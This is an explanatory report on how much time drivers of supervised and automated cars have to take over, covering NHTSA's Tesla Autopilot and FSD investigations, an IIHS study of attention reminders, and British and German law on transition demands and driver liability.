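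Drivers are tempted to wait because a car that has detected a hazard may at first behave exactly like one that has missed it. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 120 km/h and the driver sees the lorry 8 seconds ahead, at 267 metres. A system that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², would not need to start until 5.6 seconds before impact, so until then the driver cannot tell from the car's behaviour whether it has detected the lorry. A driver braking at 8 m/s² can still stop in time by starting at least 2.1 seconds before impact. That leaves 3.5 seconds between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment to brake. A driver who gives the car another two seconds to react has only 1.5 seconds left.

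Drivers also learn how attention reminders work. In 2024 the IIHS published a study in which 14 people who had never used Autopilot each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 19,500 kilometres with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every 5 kilometres. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the car to detect.

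After the first week, fewer of the reminders escalated because drivers responded to them sooner. But drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel. They seem to have learned how much inattention the system would allow. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, but their behavior suggests that a prompt response to a reminder should not be treated as evidence of supervision.

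### Tesla's Full Self-Driving: time to intervene

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also drives on city streets, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, a driver must supervise it, and Tesla now labels it "Supervised". By late 2026, two NHTSA investigations directly addressed whether drivers had time to intervene.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which 23 people were injured. The most common complaints were that cars had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. PBS reported that many drivers told regulators the car had given no warning. The agency is examining whether sudden manoeuvres of this kind "forestall the driver's supervision".

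The two situations leave drivers very different amounts of time. Some cars stopped at a red light and then set off again. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² moves 4 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 3, so a driver who is watching the light has a fair chance to brake before reaching the crossing traffic. But if a car moves into the opposing lane when an oncoming car is 60 metres away and both are doing 50 km/h, they will meet in 2.2 seconds, and the driver first has to realise that the car is not just making room for a cyclist. NHTSA noted that some of these lane changes seemed to leave drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene.

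By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla how much time passed between the first alert and each violation. For every crash, it also requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla's answers would be much better evidence than drivers' recollections, which may be mistaken or self-serving.

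Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. Such warnings do not help a driver who was ready but had only 2 seconds to act, though they are a reasonable answer to one who was watching television. Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to reply to NHTSA's questions.

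The other investigation concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind FSD's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In each crash, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

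Tesla concluded that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes there may be more than nine.

NHTSA then asked Tesla for four time intervals in its July 2026 *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026): from the view becoming obscured to the system detecting it, from detection to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asked for any research on how quickly drivers react. Tesla had to answer by 12 August.

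The same letter asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent alert is easier to miss, and drivers in the takeover experiments responded more slowly to purely visual requests, though drivers may have found the old alert annoying.

NHTSA also lists public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much of FSD. When a user asked whether it was possible to text while using the system, for example, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". This weakens Tesla's argument that it has clearly told drivers to supervise, because a driver who has read both messages may believe the more convenient one.

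*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal American crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly engaged, and notes how little the public can learn from the redacted federal records. The engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and without the timing, outsiders cannot tell whether the driver had 1 second to act or 10.

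### What crash records leave out

A driver who brakes 4 seconds before a potential collision usually avoids it, so late braking is bound to be common in any collection of crashes. NHTSA's figure of 82 per cent therefore does not mean that 82 per cent of supervising drivers react too late. If drivers had faced 1,000 similar hazards and avoided a crash in 990 of them, the crash records would contain only the other ten.

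Records of some successful interventions exist. Most of the 58 incidents in the first FSD investigation were not crashes, and in some the driver presumably braked or steered in time. But few people would report an intervention unless it frightened them.

The records also omit some crashes. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police in 2021 set off an airbag, according to NHTSA. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also prevent a report. Other manufacturers mainly learn of crashes when customers make claims, so comparing totals could make Tesla look worse simply because it collects more data.

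For these reasons, the crash investigations cannot show whether supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving. They are much better evidence of how supervision fails.

### Which failures more time could fix

The crashes and experiments contain four different failures, and a longer time budget would not help equally with each.

| Failure | Example | Effect of a longer time budget |
|---|---|---|
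| The driver is not looking | Tempe | Helps only if an alert makes the driver look up |
| The driver is looking but does not expect to act | The test-track drivers who hit an object they were watching | Little, unless the alert makes clear that the car will not respond |
| The driver recognises the problem too late | A driver who does not know that glare has blinded the cameras | Could help a great deal |
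| Nobody would have had enough time | A sudden move into the path of an oncoming car | Helps only if the car announces the manoeuvre first |

The strongest argument for giving drivers more time is that some recognise the problem too late. If the cameras gradually lose their view as the car drives towards a low sun, an alert 10 seconds earlier gives the driver time to look, slow down and take over. The car can give this warning without identifying what is ahead, as long as it detects that its cameras no longer have a clear view. The nine crashes suggest that this is difficult for FSD.

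The 19 Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 10 seconds suggest that drivers who are not looking lack attention rather than time. Checking the driver's gaze more strictly, or stopping the car when the driver fails to respond, would address that more directly. Gaze monitoring would not detect a problem with a driver who is looking but waiting for the car to act. Shared steering might help by keeping that driver involved, and so might an alert that says "brake" instead of "pay attention".

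When no driver would have had enough time to act, the car's behaviour has to change. The hazard was visible for less than 2 seconds in only eight of the 109 Autopilot crashes, and even in those an attentive driver might have reduced the impact speed. The proportion of such crashes may be higher for FSD, which makes more manoeuvres of its own and can create hazards itself.

Investigators often cannot tell whether a driver was not watching the road, or was watching and waiting. They need a recording of the driver's eyes to distinguish the two, and even that cannot show what the driver expected. Uber had a camera that made such a recording, which is why investigators know much more about the Tempe operator than about most of the Autopilot drivers.

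Warning drivers earlier about a particular obstacle also has a practical limit, because software that recognises the obstacle in time to warn them may be able to brake by itself. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact. An alert at that point would have given the operator about 3.4 seconds to start braking, which is enough for many distracted drivers. But in the simulation the software started braking by itself more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

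## Who is responsible during a handover in British and German law

If a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule just after asking its driver to take over, the driver's criminal liability in Britain will depend on whether a set period has run out. In Germany, it depends on whether the driver hesitated without good reason. Neither country's statute gives a number of seconds. The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 governs how long the car must wait.

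### Britain: immunity until the period ends

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person becomes the "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or fails to signal.

The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user still commits an offence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that opened in December 2025, says users must stay awake and in the driving seat. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a transition demand, but may not use a mobile phone. The takeover experiments offer some support for the phone ban, since drivers holding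 a device took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" takes responsibility for how the car drives. In the 2022 joint report that led to the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that a regulator be able to warn or fine these companies, or withdraw a car's authorisation.

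Section 7 of the Act, *Transition demands* (2024), defines a transition demand as a demand that the user assume control by the end of a "transition period", which starts when the car communicates the demand. The government must set requirements designed to secure five things, as far as it considers reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities.
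- The period is "long enough" for the user to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally during the period.
- The car alerts the user again when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with a user who has not taken over by then.

The requirement on disabilities could be stricter than Regulation 157, which lets a car begin with a visual signal and a sound and add vibration up to 4 seconds later. A deaf driver reading a book might notice nothing until the vibration, which could leave only 6 of the 10 seconds to respond.

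The immunity ends with the transition period, whether or not the user has touched the controls, but the user remains immune if the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the user has chosen to leave, or a user who tampered with the car to make the feature work where it should not.

A user who takes over early becomes the driver at once, but keeps some protection. For example, a user might grab the wheel half a second before a drifting car hits a barrier. The user commits no offence if the crash results from what the car did earlier and the user's own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver.

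Even so, the Act creates an awkward incentive not to take over early. A user who takes over after 3 seconds and swerves badly can be prosecuted, while one who does nothing for the whole handover period cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving. Few people will think about this in an emergency, though a lawyer might mention it when advising a cautious owner.

### Why Britain has no fixed number

According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Law Commissions suggested ten seconds as an appropriate handover period but made no specific recommendation. They left it to the developer to satisfy the regulator that its handover was safe. This fits the rest of their scheme, in which the regulator authorises each feature for particular roads and conditions.

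They were firmer about what a car may require of its user. Mondaq's *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles* explains that a car could pass their test for self-driving if it might need a human to respond to a clear and timely transition demand, but not if it needed its user to respond in time to other events outside the car. Whether a car is self-driving therefore depends less on the length of the transition period than on whether the car can manage without supervision until the period ends.

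The government may still set a minimum interval for transition demands. The call for evidence included the idea, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. It also asked for evidence on how safely drivers can resume control. A later consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*, covers the safety principles that cars must meet but leaves handovers to other parts of the framework. The department planned to consult on the draft framework in the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*.

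CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the authorisation scheme. Until that scheme starts, no car can be authorised under the Act and nobody can be a user-in-charge.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has a separate list of self-driving vehicles for insurance purposes. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should qualify, but that officials decide case by case. They look for evidence that the manufacturer has tested the system enough in Britain and that the system can follow British traffic rules. Being on this list does not bring the 2024 Act's immunity from prosecution.

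### Germany: a driver who may look away

Germany has had a law on handovers since 2017. Under section 1a of its Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a person who switches on an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver. Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, as long as they stay alert enough to take over whenever the law requires it.

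Under German law, the driver must resume control *unverzüglich*, usually translated as "without undue delay", when the system requests it or when the driver recognises, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer exist. For example, a driver might look up and see that a system designed only for motorways is still driving after the car has left the motorway.

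The German federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) explains that *unverzüglich* means "without culpable hesitation", and that this depends on the individual case. The car must show the need for a takeover with "sufficient time in reserve" (in translation), which is no more precise.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) replaced "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in both sections, but it did not change the duties or make either phrase clearer. According to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026), the amendment was due to take effect on 1 July.

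The duty to react to obvious circumstances is the hardest part to reconcile with permission to look away. A driver watching a film may miss something that would be obvious to anyone watching the road. If "obvious" means obvious to an attentive driver, drivers can make little use of the permission, because they have to keep watching the road. If it means obvious to someone absorbed in a film, the duty covers only dramatic events, such as heavy shaking or other drivers sounding their horns. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected the courts to settle this, and warned that the uncertainty could affect early adopters. The courts will have few chances to settle it if there are hardly any such cars on the road.

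Section 1a of the German law also requires that the driver be able to override the system or switch it off "at any time". UN Regulation 157 lets a car suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre. On a literal reading, a car that did both at once would comply with Regulation 157 but not with section 1a.

### Words and seconds

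Both statutes describe the time for a handover in words rather than numbers, but the wording binds different people. In Britain, the government must turn the phrase "long enough" into requirements before the car goes on the road, so the period should be fixed by the time a user receives a demand to take control. In Germany, the driver must act "without undue delay", and what that means in a particular case may become clear only when a court rules on it after a crash.

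If the law describes how promptly a driver must respond instead of setting a limit in seconds, the driver's circumstances can be taken into account. Someone who has to put down a hot drink may reasonably need longer than someone with empty hands, while a driver who immediately sees a hazard has no good reason to finish reading a paragraph first. With a fixed limit, both drivers would be allowed to wait until the last moment.

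The weakness of the German duty is that courts may judge drivers with hindsight. After a crash, 6 seconds can look like a long time to do nothing, even though a minority of ordinary volunteers in the experiments took at least that long. Drivers also cannot know in advance how much time a judge will allow them, as they can when the law sets a fixed period.

If a crash happens close to the deadline, the car's data recorder may not show whether it came before or after, because the recorder's timestamps need only be accurate to within a second. In Britain, that uncertainty would disadvantage the user, who has to prove that the deadline had not passed. A statute that makes liability depend on a deadline needs a more accurate clock than one that makes it depend on whether the driver acted reasonably.

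### Six seconds without a response

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h on a motorway when it reaches unexpected roadworks and issues a transition demand with a 10-second transition period. The driver has been watching a film and does not respond. After 6 seconds and 167 metres, the car drifts partly out of its lane and a van hits it.

In Britain, once the Act is in force, the driver would be immune from a charge of careless driving because the transition period would still have 4 seconds to run, and the car was supposed to drive safely until the period ended. The driver would have to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period was still running. The regulator could then investigate the company responsible for the car.

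If the regulator had authorised only 5 seconds, the driver would have lost the basic immunity one second before the crash. But the vehicle's drift out of the lane might also count as a failure to deal safely with the missed takeover. The driver would only need enough evidence to raise that possibility, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The driver might therefore find the case easier to defend after the deadline than before it, at least on this point.

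The result could be different if the car had behaved as designed. The Law Commissions recommended that a car whose user does not take over should come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commissions' joint report*. If the van hit the back of a car that had stopped this way, the user could be responsible for any offence arising from stopping there, because the car would not have failed.

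In Germany, a court would have to decide whether 6 seconds amounted to culpable hesitation. It might consider whether the demand was easy to notice, what the driver was doing, and how urgent the situation looked. Regulation 157 makes the car wait 10 seconds, which would help the driver's case but not decide it, because a car can be required to wait longer than a driver is entitled to. The court would also have to decide whether a prompt takeover would have prevented the crash. Drivers often steer unsteadily just after a takeover, so someone who took the wheel after 3 seconds might have drifted too.

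Compensation follows different rules from punishment. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage caused by its operation even without being at fault. The keeper generally cannot avoid liability by blaming a technical defect. The law also presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves they took the necessary care. Injured people can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for a court to decide whether the driver hesitated. The car must record when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps to distinguish a late response from a system fault.

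The table adds a supervised car, in which the driver has looked away for the same 6 seconds.

| | Britain, user-in-charge | Germany, automated driving | Supervised car, either country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role | User-in-charge | Driver | Driver |
| May the person look away beforehand? | Yes | Yes, if still able to notice a request | No |
| What matters after 6 seconds | Whether the transition period has ended | Whether the driver hesitated culpably | Whether the driver was driving with proper care |

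The driver of a supervised car is responsible from the first second, even without a warning. The German government's 2021 evaluation confirms that looking away from the road in a car with only driver assistance can count as negligence. In Britain, such a car fails the self-driving test because it needs a person to monitor it and intervene immediately, so its driver never becomes a user-in-charge.

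### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can be blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

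The prosecution that followed the Tempe crash is a test of this argument. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator of the test car was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

This outcome supports Elish's account of who gets blamed. Uber's decisions had contributed to the crash, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much of the responsibility was hers.

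The case is weaker evidence that the driver had little real control. The car's alert came too late to help her, but according to the NTSB, she could have responded in time if she had been watching the road. Her conduct can deserve punishment even if the company's decisions made the crash much more likely. A driver who was watching the road when a car suddenly swerved into oncoming traffic would fit Elish's argument far better.

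The Automated Vehicles Act would not have protected the operator, because her job was to supervise the car. For people who do not have to supervise, the Act removes much of the problem Elish describes, since a company is responsible for the driving and the user is immune until the transition period ends. German law leaves more of the risk with the driver, who legally remains the driver throughout and may have to justify a few seconds of delay.

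The main argument for holding the driver solely responsible in a supervised car is that it keeps drivers attentive. Drivers who believe that the manufacturer will share the blame may check the road less often. A single rule is also easy to understand, and it avoids a dispute after every crash about whether the driver or the software was in control.

The threat of liability probably discourages some drivers from picking up a phone. But the Tempe operator knew that watching the road was her job and still looked away. The threat is also remote for someone whose car has driven for months without a fault. It can help even less with drivers who are watching the road but expect the car to react, like those in the experiment by Victor and colleagues.

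The argument also doesn't require the driver to be the only one responsible. A court can punish a driver for watching television, and a regulator can penalise the manufacturer for a design that predictably lets drivers stop paying attention. The driver would have just as much reason to watch the road, and the manufacturer would have more reason to improve its monitoring and warnings.
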